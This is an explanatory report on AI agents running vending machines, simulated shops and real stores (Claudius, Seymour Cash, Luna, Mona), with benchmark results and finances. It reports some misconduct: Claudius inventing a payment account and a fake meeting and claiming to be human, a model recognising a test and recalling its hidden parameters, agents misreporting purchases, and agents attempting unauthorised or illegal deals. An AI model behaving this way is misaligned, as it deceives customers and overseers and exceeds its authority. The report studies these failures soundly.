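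Opus 4.8 may have done poorly partly because it lost information as it worked. Andon Labs had set the model to reason as much as possible before acting. At a lower setting, it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At the highest setting, it produced about five times as much reasoning text. This filled the context window more often, so the program had to condense older material more than twice as many times. The company hypothesizes that the agent lost information each time.

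The same explanation did not fit the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it scored well below Opus 4.7 at every setting and that its scores varied little between settings.

When Andon Labs tested a later version, it observed that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and remembered the published paper, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recalled that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. This could give it an unfair advantage, since agents are supposed to discover how customers behave through trading. It still came only twelfth, because its orders were too small for wholesale prices and it bargained weakly. It also suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that customer complaints were test questions.

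### How much runs differ now

The leaderboard gives a spread for each score but doesn't define it. It could be the standard deviation, which measures how far individual runs typically fall from their average, or the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in that average. With five runs, the standard error is less than half the standard deviation.

The leading models no longer have runs that end with nothing, whether the published figures are standard deviations or standard errors. If one run in five ended with nothing and the other four finished with equal balances, the standard deviation would be 56% of the average and the standard error 25%. Any differences among the other four would make both larger. The highest figure published for the ten leading models in September was 19%, for Claude Opus 5, which is below both values.

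Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results in the first version varied far more. Two runs were at or below $500 and three averaged about $3,375, so the standard deviation must have been at least 70% of the average. In the current top ten, the largest standard deviation is about 42% of the model's average if the current figures are standard errors, or 19% if they are standard deviations.

The remaining differences between runs are large enough to make close rankings doubtful. Claude Opus 5 finished only $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, much less than the published spread of either model's results. GPT-6 Astra's lead of more than $4,000 over Opus 5 is much harder to attribute to luck.

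### A simulated online shop

Checking whether these results hold outside Andon Labs' simulation requires a test with different rules and authors. For *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online shop and ran eight models in it for a simulated year of trading. More than half of the team works for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models in the test.

The shop keeps no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop buys it from a wholesaler, who ships it to the customer. The simulator uses 98,843 real products from 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace, along with a year of recorded demand for each. An agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash, a deposit of 1,000 yuan and room to list 50 products. It can act every 12 hours, or 730 times in the year, using 26 tools. The final score is the sum of its cash, deposit and the money it has yet to receive.

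In simplified form, the expected number of orders for a product in a given hour is:

expected orders = recorded daily demand × share for that hour × store rating × listing exposure × (price ÷ reference price)<sup>−elasticity</sup>

With an elasticity of 2, for example, a price 10% above the reference would reduce orders by about 17%. A new listing gains exposure at first and then slowly loses it, so demand will fade if the agent leaves its shop alone. The simulator draws the actual number of orders at random around the expected level.

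The effects of a bad decision can take a long time to appear. Each order uses cash immediately, but refunds and bad reviews come later. Bad reviews also lower the whole store's rating, which reduces demand for every product. An agent has to trace a late complaint to the listing that caused it and then decide whether to replace the product.

Shi, Tao and colleagues ran each model three times with each of two scaffolds, ReAct and Hermes, for 48 runs in total. ReAct is a minimal loop, while Hermes adds planning, memory and the ability to run code. Three people with no experience of selling online also played, as did a simple program that followed fixed rules. The table shows some of the averages. The activity column shows the share of opportunities to act in which each player used at least one tool during its least active 30 days.

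| Player | Final net assets (yuan) | Orders | Profit margin | Activity in least active 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51.3% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35,560 | 1,808 | 39.9% | 31.7% |
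| Fixed rules | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20,660 | 925 | 44.5% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | 6,560 | 450 | 41.9% | 30.6% |

Every combination of model and scaffold made money on average, which fits the improvement in Vending-Bench 2. But the best earned only 27.3% as much as the human participants, and the fixed rules beat six of the sixteen combinations. The human figure is more reliable than Andon Labs' $63,000 because people achieved it, though there were only three participants.

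The Hermes scaffold raised average net assets by 53.3%. It nearly tripled the result for Qwen3.7-Max but slightly lowered Kimi K2.6's. A ranking based on one scaffold, such as Andon Labs', may therefore change with another.

Results also continued to vary between runs. Across three runs, the standard deviation was 3.3% of the average for GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct but 55.1% for Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, the highest earner. Three runs are too few to measure spread accurately, but a difference this large suggests that consistency depends on the model and scaffold, and that high earners are not necessarily consistent.

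Some agents still broke down. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, although it still had ways to improve matters, and it did nothing in 355 of its 523 remaining opportunities to act. In another, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered day 285 as the end of the test. It stopped filling empty places in the shop on day 282, with 83 days left, and realised its mistake only after day 285 had passed. Like the complaint to the FBI, both failures began with a false belief that the agent did not check.

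Claude Opus 4.8 underused its selling space in both simulations. In Vending-Bench 2 it often left its machine mostly empty. In MerchantBench it filled fewer than half of its 50 product places on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol filled them all. In one run it cut its range from 47 products to three because it wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, when demand for each product was independent of the others. The two simulations have different rules and different authors, so the weakness probably comes from the model rather than from either test.

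Results were worse in another outside simulation, *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on running a supermarket for 180 days. Only a few stayed in business to the end. Even the strongest runs fell far behind a comparison strategy, but that strategy had information the agents lacked, so the gap overstates how much better a real manager could do.

Agents that stayed active did not always do well. In MerchantBench, GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct worked steadily all year and made 7,257 tool calls, close to the human average of 8,311, but ended with less than a fifth of the human participants' net assets. It kept a 51% profit margin on 996 orders, while the human participants accepted a 35% margin and filled nearly ten times as many orders. They also moved into more expensive products as their cash grew, and returned to cheaper, faster-selling ones when those experiments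 failed.

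## What happened in office shops with real customers

In March and April 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money. Halfway through, it claimed for about a day to be a person. Anthropic and Andon Labs later changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and by the end of the year the shop had few loss-making weeks. The agents still needed a lot of human help, and neither company has published full accounts.

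### The first shop at Anthropic

Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius to distinguish it from ordinary uses of Claude. In its instructions, Anthropic told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic published these instructions with a placeholder for the opening balance, so readers can't compare the loss with the starting amount.

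Claudius could search the web, send emails, keep notes and change the prices on the checkout tablet. It could also hire Andon Labs' staff by the hour for physical work, such as restocking the fridge. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and paid through the payment app Venmo. Anthropic told Claudius that it could sell things other than office snacks.

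The customers, money and goods in the first phase were real, but the buying was partly simulated because Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler. The phase therefore provides little evidence of how Claudius would have bargained with an outside supplier.

Claudius did some parts of the job well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. Another employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a block of very dense metal. Others wanted one too, and Claudius began to offer what it called "specialty metal items". It also started a pre-order service after someone suggested it, and it refused requests for dangerous goods.

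Claudius's commercial judgement was much worse. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States, it replied that it would keep the request in mind, passing up about $85 before delivery costs. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free. For a time, it told customers to send their payments to a Venmo account it had invented.

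Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's net value to a large purchase of metal cubes that Claudius then priced below cost. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they would cost, and it also gave discounts to customers who asked. ITC.ua's *Claude the chatbot ran a convenience store for a month* puts the total loss at about $200 in its headline, but Anthropic's text gives no figure.

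Claudius did not reliably learn from correction. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and stop issuing discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It could turn the criticism into a plan, so its difficulty was in keeping to the plan when customers asked for discounts.

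Anthropic suggests two causes that would fit this pattern. Memory was a serious weakness of the first setup, and Claude's training as a helpful assistant may have made it too ready to agree. Petersson gave Latent Space a similar explanation. He and Backlund had wanted an entrepreneur that might stock an unusual item once five other people had asked for it, but the agent did what each person asked for.

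### The identity episode

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that Anthropic's chart of the shop's net value runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025. If trading began on 13 March, the agent's strangest failure came 18 days later, about halfway through the run.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find another restocking service. In messages overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs in person.

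The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius reacted with alarm and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its private notes described a meeting with the security team where it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to work.

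In the first Vending-Bench, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered by rereading an email and correcting its mistake about a delivery. Claudius instead invented a second false story to explain the first. Its recovery also depended on luck, because a week later it would not have had April Fool's Day as an excuse.

Anthropic does not know what set off the episode. It acknowledges that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive and that Claudius had discovered some of them. For example, Claudius's instructions said it would communicate by email, but it was using Slack. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said of the blazer and tie, "we just genuinely don't know."

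### Breakdowns in later office shops

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius a manager, another Claude agent named Seymour Cash. Staff sometimes woke up to find that the two had been writing to each other all night. In one exchange Anthropic published, the agents congratulated each other on "eternal transcendence" and on going from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents in under 13 hours. They had written 27 notes about this progress.

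Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that when they grouped all the agents' messages by meaning, one group consisted of religious and existential messages, many full of emojis. Petersson hypothesizes that when two agents talk for hours, their context windows fill with their own words instead of outside information, and they drift towards whatever their training made most natural. Anthropic compares the episode to a "spiritual bliss" pattern it had already described in Claude 4 models, which suggests that the tendency came from the model rather than the shop. Firmer instructions eventually stopped the all-night conversations.

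The standard Vending-Bench could not have revealed this problem because its main agent has no colleague to chat with, only a sub-agent that carries out tasks.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes another breakdown. It began when customers asked for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff paid by hand, and the staff did not respond for a while. By the time the manager agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, noted that it had waited more than 30 minutes, it was writing in capital letters about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and the permanent destruction of its business. It also created many notes and tasks in the same style, most of them useless.

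According to the company, agents' language often becomes more extreme as they read their own and each other's messages, and in the worst cases they become so convinced of an emergency that they stop using their tools efficiently. The payment crisis resembles the breakdowns in the first Vending-Bench more closely than the identity episode does. The office agent panicked when people were busy, much as the simulated agents did over goods that would have arrived by the afternoon.

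None of these office breakdowns ended a business permanently, whereas several in the simulation did. People in the offices could answer an agent's question, rewrite its instructions or place another order. An agent that stopped working in the simulation received only an automatic message telling it to continue.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later with Sonnet 4.5. It did not train either model specifically to run a shop. The founders told Latent Space that they also split Claudius into parallel branches with some shared memory, because one agent could not keep up with ten conversations at once. Most of the other changes addressed particular faults of the first shop.

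| Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| Stock list that always showed what each item had cost | Selling below cost |
| Software for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders | Losing track of earlier dealings |
| Web browser for looking up prices and delivery times | Poor information about suppliers |
| Links that let customers pay before Claudius ordered | Customers who did not pay for special orders |
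| Required checks on price and delivery before each quote | Low prices and optimistic promises |
| Manager agent | Too many discounts and free items |
| Separate agent for custom merchandise | Heavy demand for branded clothing and gifts |

Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius often answered a request for a new product with a low price and an early delivery date. After the change, it had to research both before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but they were more realistic.

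The manager, Seymour Cash, was less successful. It set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it. After it started, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. It refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled, which may have cancelled out some of the savings. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, while a full refund costs $10. If a shop cut its discounts from 100 to 20 but its refunds rose from 10 to 30, it would save $160 on discounts and lose another $200 in refunds. Anthropic has not published the amounts, but it concludes that the business may have started to make money in spite of the manager.

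Claudius and the manager agent ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared the same blind spots. Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, and the manager would make an exception. After enough of these exchanges, Backlund said, the two agents held the same view.

The manager also got numbers wrong. In one message, it reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and said $12,287.25 remained. The correct figure was $12,350.80.

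Anthropic had more success with the merchandise agent, Clothius, perhaps because it had a clearly separate job. Clothius designed and ordered products such as T-shirts, hats and a popular stress ball, and many of them sold at a decent profit. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, and doing so became easier after Andon Labs bought a laser machine and engraved the cubes itself.

By December 2025, the business had two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. Anthropic reported that the business had largely eliminated loss-making weeks across all of them but could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. Graham had told CBS News in November that it had "lost quite a bit of money".

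These statements are compatible, because a shop can make money in most recent weeks without having recovered its earlier losses. Anthropic also doesn't explain in its account which costs it deducted to calculate profit. If it left out the cost of running the models or paying people to stock the shelves, a week shown as profitable on the chart could actually have lost money.

### Why no single change can take the credit

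Anthropic marked several of these changes on its chart of the shop's performance, including the customer software and the new locations. The chart shows whether results improved after each one, but other things were changing in the same weeks.

Discounts fell by 80% after the manager arrived, but better instructions also made Claudius less generous, and Anthropic's employees were growing tired of asking for deals. A newer model might have given fewer discounts even without a manager. To measure the manager's effect, the researchers would have needed two similar shops with the same model, tools and customers, and a manager in only one.

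Expansion also makes the profit figures harder to interpret. Anthropic combined the results from all its locations, so a new site with keen customers could have raised the total even if the original shop had not improved. The merchandise agent also changed what the business sold, and custom products may simply have been more profitable than snacks.

The *Wall Street Journal* trial came closest to a direct comparison because reporters tested the setups from both phases. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the first setup lost more than $1,000 and the second accepted forged documents as real.

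The visible costs and required checks probably helped, because they acted directly on one of the first shop's main faults, selling below cost. The manager is less likely to have helped, since it approved most of the concessions it was supposed to prevent. These are inferences, and nobody has measured how much any of these changes contributed.

### Legal risks that the simulations left out

During the second phase, an Anthropic engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor its manager, Seymour Cash, saw a problem. Seymour Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and $0.65.

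This was a poor deal for the shop. The manager had found wholesale prices between $0.50 and $0.80 a pound. If onions cost $0.80 in January, the shop would owe the engineer $60, and if they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60. The terms in the manager's message included no fee for taking this risk, so the shop would have been betting on onion prices with no profit margin.

The plan was also illegal, because the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans onion futures contracts, which are agreements that fix a price now for a sale at a later date. Another employee pointed this out, and the manager cancelled the plan.

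Many human shopkeepers wouldn't have known about this law either, but most would probably have asked why a snack shop should trade in onion prices. No agent had faced a risk like this in the simulations. Customers in Vending-Bench can't propose contracts, so a designer would have had to anticipate the onion problem and write it into the program.

An employee told Claudius that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying. Claudius first proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. It then tried to hire the employee who had reported the thefts as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It dropped the idea when another employee told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

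### Seven machines and no meaningful profit

Andon Labs reported on a wider group of office shops in August 2025, between Anthropic's two accounts. Its seven machines had taken in $14,000 by then, about $2,000 per machine, or $28 for each of their 500 or so users. Seymour Cash's quarterly target of $15,000 was more than all seven machines had sold since they opened.

None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in. A person also had to approve the final step of each purchase. When customers led an agent into a bad decision, reminding it to make a profit often corrected its behavior. The agents would presumably have done worse without this help.

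Two incidents show how poor the agents' judgement could be. In one, a customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 for new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking about licensing some, but a human reviewer stopped it. In the other, an agent ran a promotion that priced everything at $1, and later calculated that it had taken $40 for goods that would cost it about $493,000. It cancelled the orders after someone asked whether the promotion made financial sense.

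The report doesn't break down profit by machine or model, so readers can't tell whether some of the six models ran a shop better than others. It also came out before Anthropic began using Sonnet 4.5, so its finding that no agent made a meaningful profit applies to the models and scaffolds of mid-2025. Later results could have been better.

### Whether people could do better

Petersson says that later results were much better, and he doubts that people could now outperform the agent at Anthropic by much. In June 2026, he told Lichtenberg that the machine had done so well after six months that it "started to become a bit boring". Andon Labs also gave its agents' progress as a reason for moving on to a full-size shop. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* quotes the company as saying that running vending machines "is too easy for them now".

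The published figures offer little support for this. The first shop would have reached six months in autumn 2025, shortly before Graham and Anthropic gave much less favourable accounts of its finances. The best evidence in Petersson's favour is Anthropic's chart, which shows loss-making weeks becoming rare. Lichtenberg's article contains no profit figures, and neither company has published any for 2026 that would show whether the improvement continued.

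Backlund's account to Latent Space suggests further progress. He said that with a newer Sonnet model, Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low. The two agents had also divided the work sensibly, with Claudius handling daily requests while Seymour Cash developed new projects, such as a mystery box. They still had trouble coordinating. In one case, Seymour Cash told Claudius to leave a purchase to it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and completed the order before reading the message.

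An outside visitor was less impressed with the shop. Futurism quotes Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who wrote about Anthropic's machine for *The New Yorker* and found Japanese cider and "a moldering bag of russet potatoes" in the fridge. He called the supplies of dry goods on top of it "iffy". Like Petersson's account, this is one person's impression.

To test Petersson's claim, someone would have to put a person in charge of a similar office shop, with the same budget and help, and compare the profits. Nobody has published such a comparison. The closest human results come from simulations, and Petersson told Latent Space that models were still "way worse" than a person would be at Vending-Bench.

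He could still be right about the office machine, because it may leave little room for improvement. A small shop in a building with free drinks has limited customers and shelf space, so an experienced manager might earn only slightly more there than a competent agent. In that case, the agent would be close to human performance on this machine, but the result would be weak evidence about a business with more to gain from good management.

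In a trial at *Fortune* before the magazine's June 2026 conference, an Andon Labs agent named Vendo struggled to handle requests from many people, a weakness that also matters in an office shop. About 25 journalists asked it to buy supplies. It lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the event. The goods arrived just in time. Petersson acknowledged that such agents are very good at a single task but become "a bit overwhelmed" when people ask for a hundred things at once.

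## What happened in shops open to the public

Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and Andon Café in Stockholm opened in April 2026 and were still losing money in the autumn. The agents that run them, Luna and Mona, handled most of the work of setting up a business. They have been much less reliable at ordering the right goods, remembering earlier decisions and understanding what is happening on the premises.

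### What the agents control

Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, designed the brand, decided the opening hours and commissioned a muralist, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna runs the shop, at 2102 Union Street, through security cameras, email and a phone line.

Reports differ on which model Luna uses. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, names Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have changed the model at some point. But Stan's account is probably more reliable, because TechFeed dates the shop's opening to 2025, a year too early.

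Lukas Petersson says in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm* that the café was partly a test of how an agent would cope with European bureaucracy. Hanna Petersson, who works for Andon Labs, told the Associated Press that the company gave the agent, Mona, simple instructions: run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details. Landymore (2026) repeats her account in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* and adds that Mona sends its orders to the baristas over Slack.

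Andon Labs first ran Mona on Google's Gemini but had moved it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by June. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak, interviewed for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, believed the company wanted to compare how the two models managed a business. He found Mona relaxed and open to ideas on Gemini, but on GPT-5.5 it counted supplies down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns.

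Lichtenberg reports in Fortune that Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff. When the company opened the shop, it promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, then added "For now." Mona can't legally employ anyone either, so the baristas' contracts are presumably with Andon Labs too. A company employee who lives near the café looks after the till and the technical side but rarely visits.

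Accounts differ on what people still approve. Lukas Petersson describes the businesses as having no human "decision-makers". Luna told Sherwood News in a phone interview that a "board of advisers" at Andon Labs helps with certain things. A reporter for the San Francisco news site SFGate, quoted at length in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that people have to rubber-stamp every decision Luna makes. Even if approval is required, people don't seem to check purchases closely, since 120 eggs and thousands of rubber gloves reached the café. They do review decisions to dismiss someone.

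### Getting the businesses open

Mona arranged the café's electricity and internet, applied for food permits and secured a permit for outdoor seating. It also found a source of coffee beans, set the menu prices and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. This work involved outside organisations that had no reason to make it easy for an AI. It also suits a language model, because most of it consists of forms and emails, and each task ends when an official or a supplier agrees.

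Both agents recruited their own staff. Mona advertised on LinkedIn and said in the first line that an AI was hiring. About 30 people applied, including some with doctorates and some from technology companies. Mona passed over those candidates and interviewed Grzelczak, who had four years' experience making coffee. He dressed up for the video call, in which Mona used only a voice.

Luna posted job listings and interviewed applicants by phone. Andon Labs, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, says Luna did this because it knew it needed people. Metodo Viral criticises Luna for applying its criteria too rigidly and rejecting keen applicants who lacked experience. Mona also preferred experienced applicants, which seems to have worked at least in the case of Grzelczak, who was still running the counter in June. Luna's choices were less successful, since one person it hired was late for most shifts.

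After 13 days of trading, Luna wrote in a post called *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing and that it had started a book club and made consignment deals with local artists. Under a consignment deal, a shop pays for an item only after a customer buys it, which makes sense for a new business because unsold stock costs it nothing. The claims in the post are the agent's own, and Luna has told journalists things about the shop that weren't true.

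Some staff speak well of their managers. A clerk at Andon Market told *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that Luna was a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also reports satisfied employees alongside the losses. In Stockholm, Grzelczak asked for a proper sandwich fridge, but Mona looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate instead. It did agree to stop having sandwiches made in advance when he pointed out that they went bad before anyone bought them.

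### Where the money went

Neither business has published accounts, but both display their finances on screens in the shop, and visiting journalists have copied down the figures. Andon Market's August balance comes from LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), and its September balance from SFGate. The café's figures come from the Associated Press in May, the *Nextgov/FCW* visit in June, and Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

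| Date in 2026 | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| March | $100,000 to start | 300,000 kronor to start (about $28,000) |
| Early May | – | Less than $5,000 left, after more than $5,700 in sales |
| June | – | 18,486 kronor left (about $1,700) |
| Mid-August | $61,186 left | – |
| September | About $60,000 left | – |
| November | – | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days |

In April, Luna predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU that this was unlikely, and they were right. The shop's balance had fallen by $38,814 by mid-August, or nearly $7,800 a month, but it fell by only about $1,200 over the next month.

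The slower fall suggests that much of the early spending went on one-time costs such as the mural, the fittings and the first stock, and that the reported balance is incomplete. Lichtenberg reported that Luna had hired two full-time workers. If each earned $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $6,900 a month before rent. SFGate may have rounded its figure, but even if the true balance was $55,000, the fall since August would have been less than the wages alone.

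Sales apparently did not cover the difference, since SFGate reported that the shop's revenue was far below even its token cost, the fee for running the model. Andon Labs cites high rent and staff wages as reasons both businesses lose money, according to technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary of a company post. The company probably pays some of these costs from another account, in which case the shop's full loss is larger than the screen shows.

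The café's accounts also have gaps. The Associated Press put the original budget at just over $21,000, but the café's screen showed $28,000. Andon Labs may have added money, or the two figures may cover different things. By either figure, the café had spent most of its budget by early May, less than a month after opening. Andon Labs attributed much of this to one-time setup costs and hoped the business would start to make money after those were paid.

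The screen's record starts on 15 March, about five weeks before customers arrived, so setup costs account for part of the 93.8% loss it showed in June, but not for the later losses. On the day of the *Nextgov/FCW* visit, the café lost another 715 kronor (about $67) before lunch. At that rate, the remaining money would have lasted 26 more mornings. The café was still open and still unprofitable in November, so Andon Labs must have put in more money or paid some of the bills itself.

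Customers had also become scarce. The café took about three weeks to make its first $5,700 in sales, or roughly $300 a day. Ten purchases would have to average $30 each to match that, which is high for coffee and a bun. Many of the early customers probably came to see a café run by an AI. Luna had already written in its post that curiosity would not sustain a three-year lease.

Tuutti reports that Mona's token costs matched or exceeded the day's revenue on many days in November. On those days the café could not have made a profit even if it had paid nothing for coffee, rent or staff. This is weaker evidence that AI is too expensive, because ten purchases might bring in $50 to $100, and a human manager's wages for a day would be more than that. The café's basic problem was having too few customers to support any manager, human or AI.

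These bills are still far higher than those in the simulations. Running GPT-6 Astra in Vending-Bench 2 cost just over $2 per simulated day. If Mona's tokens cost $50 on a quiet day, a year of such days would cost more than $18,000. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but the workloads differ too. A real manager has to answer staff, suppliers and customers whenever they write or call, and some tasks, such as checking stock, take the same work for ten customers as for a hundred.

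### Errors about the premises and past orders

Mona made many of its mistakes because it lacked practical knowledge of the café. When the staff said they couldn't cook its 120 eggs without a stove, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they warned that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Both answers sound reasonable based only on a list of ingredients and equipment, but anyone who had stood in the kitchen or made one of the sandwiches would have seen the problem.

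The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf visible to customers and called it the "Hall of Shame", according to the Andon Labs post quoted by Willison.

A similar gap caused trouble when Mona booked a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday without working out how the driver would get in. The driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. Deliveries in Vending-Bench don't require anyone to let a driver in.

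Luna can see its shop through cameras and photographs, but this hasn't always helped. *IEEE Spectrum* found that it repeatedly mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to remove it. It also told him to check things in the back room when he was the only person on the sales floor, and he sometimes ignored the request. He said it was "almost like I'm running the store," with an AI that has a checklist. A good clerk can hide this kind of weakness by ignoring bad instructions.

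Other errors involved memory. Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a café with only a few employees. At ten purchases a day and one napkin per purchase, the napkins would last 600 days. Hanna Petersson blamed the context window, saying that once an order drops out of it, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past." With no record of earlier orders, an agent buys the same supplies again.

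This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and on others ordered it too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An agent has to decide on the bread order every day, and it can miss the deadline even if it remembers every earlier order. The problem also continued after GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini. When *Nextgov/FCW* visited, GPT-5.5 was checking supplies box by box, but it hadn't ordered any cinnamon buns and most of the menu was unavailable.

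Artem Yatsenko, a Ukrainian restaurateur quoted in InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), blamed the trouble on an order to run a café without a proper framework for doing it, rather than on a stupid AI. Anthropic's office shop offers some support for this view, since Claudius quoted better prices once it had to research each one first. A rule that made Mona check its stock and recent invoices before every purchase might have prevented the glove orders, but Mona would not have learned from it that whole eggs explode in a high-speed oven.

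Reports of another incident conflict. *Nextgov/FCW* reported that Mona booked an event for 150 people and failed to tell the staff, while InternetUA reported that it warned a barista about an event for 150 people that nobody had planned. The incident therefore can't be counted as evidence that Mona failed to pass on information or that it made up an event.

On the Saturday after the grand opening, Luna had not arranged the shifts in time, and Metodo Viral describes a rapid series of attempted fixes that looked like panic. The episode resembles the start of a breakdown in the first Vending-Bench, but Luna kept working and the shop opened on later days.

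### A shop with little that people wanted

Luna had almost complete freedom over what to sell, and it chose books, candles, prints, board games and branded merchandise. The books included Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a warning about advanced AI. SFGate's reporter thought the stock looked like unwanted Christmas presents or the children's section of a museum gift shop, and found only a small choice of snacks and drinks.

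The reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers, although the street is good for passing trade. When *IEEE Spectrum* talked to the clerk about an hour into a shift, two people had come in, and both had taken free pins and stickers without buying anything. Two short visits can't establish how many people usually come in, but the falling balance fits both accounts.

Customers also have to buy from Luna instead of the clerk. The SFGate reporter had to ask for an Olipop, a brand of soda, through a telephone receiver, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The sale went through after the reporter explained, but it took longer than paying the clerk would have. Curious visitors may enjoy such a call, but it gives ordinary shoppers a reason to go elsewhere.

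Choosing stock for a boutique is harder than filling a vending machine. Most people recognise a can of soda and know roughly what it should cost. A boutique depends on taste, and its manager can't tell from slow sales whether the goods, the price or the lack of passers-by is to blame. Luna's range might have failed under a human manager too, as many small shops do.

### The dismissed employee

In mid-August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee, the first time an AI manager had done so as far as the company knew. The story spread quickly, starting with early reports such as *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). The details suggest that Luna had been too lenient for months and acted only when people prompted it.

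Six days before hiring the employee, Luna wrote a staff handbook. According to TechFeed, it called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued. The employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, so the third late arrival must have come by the ninth shift. Once, when working alone, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late.

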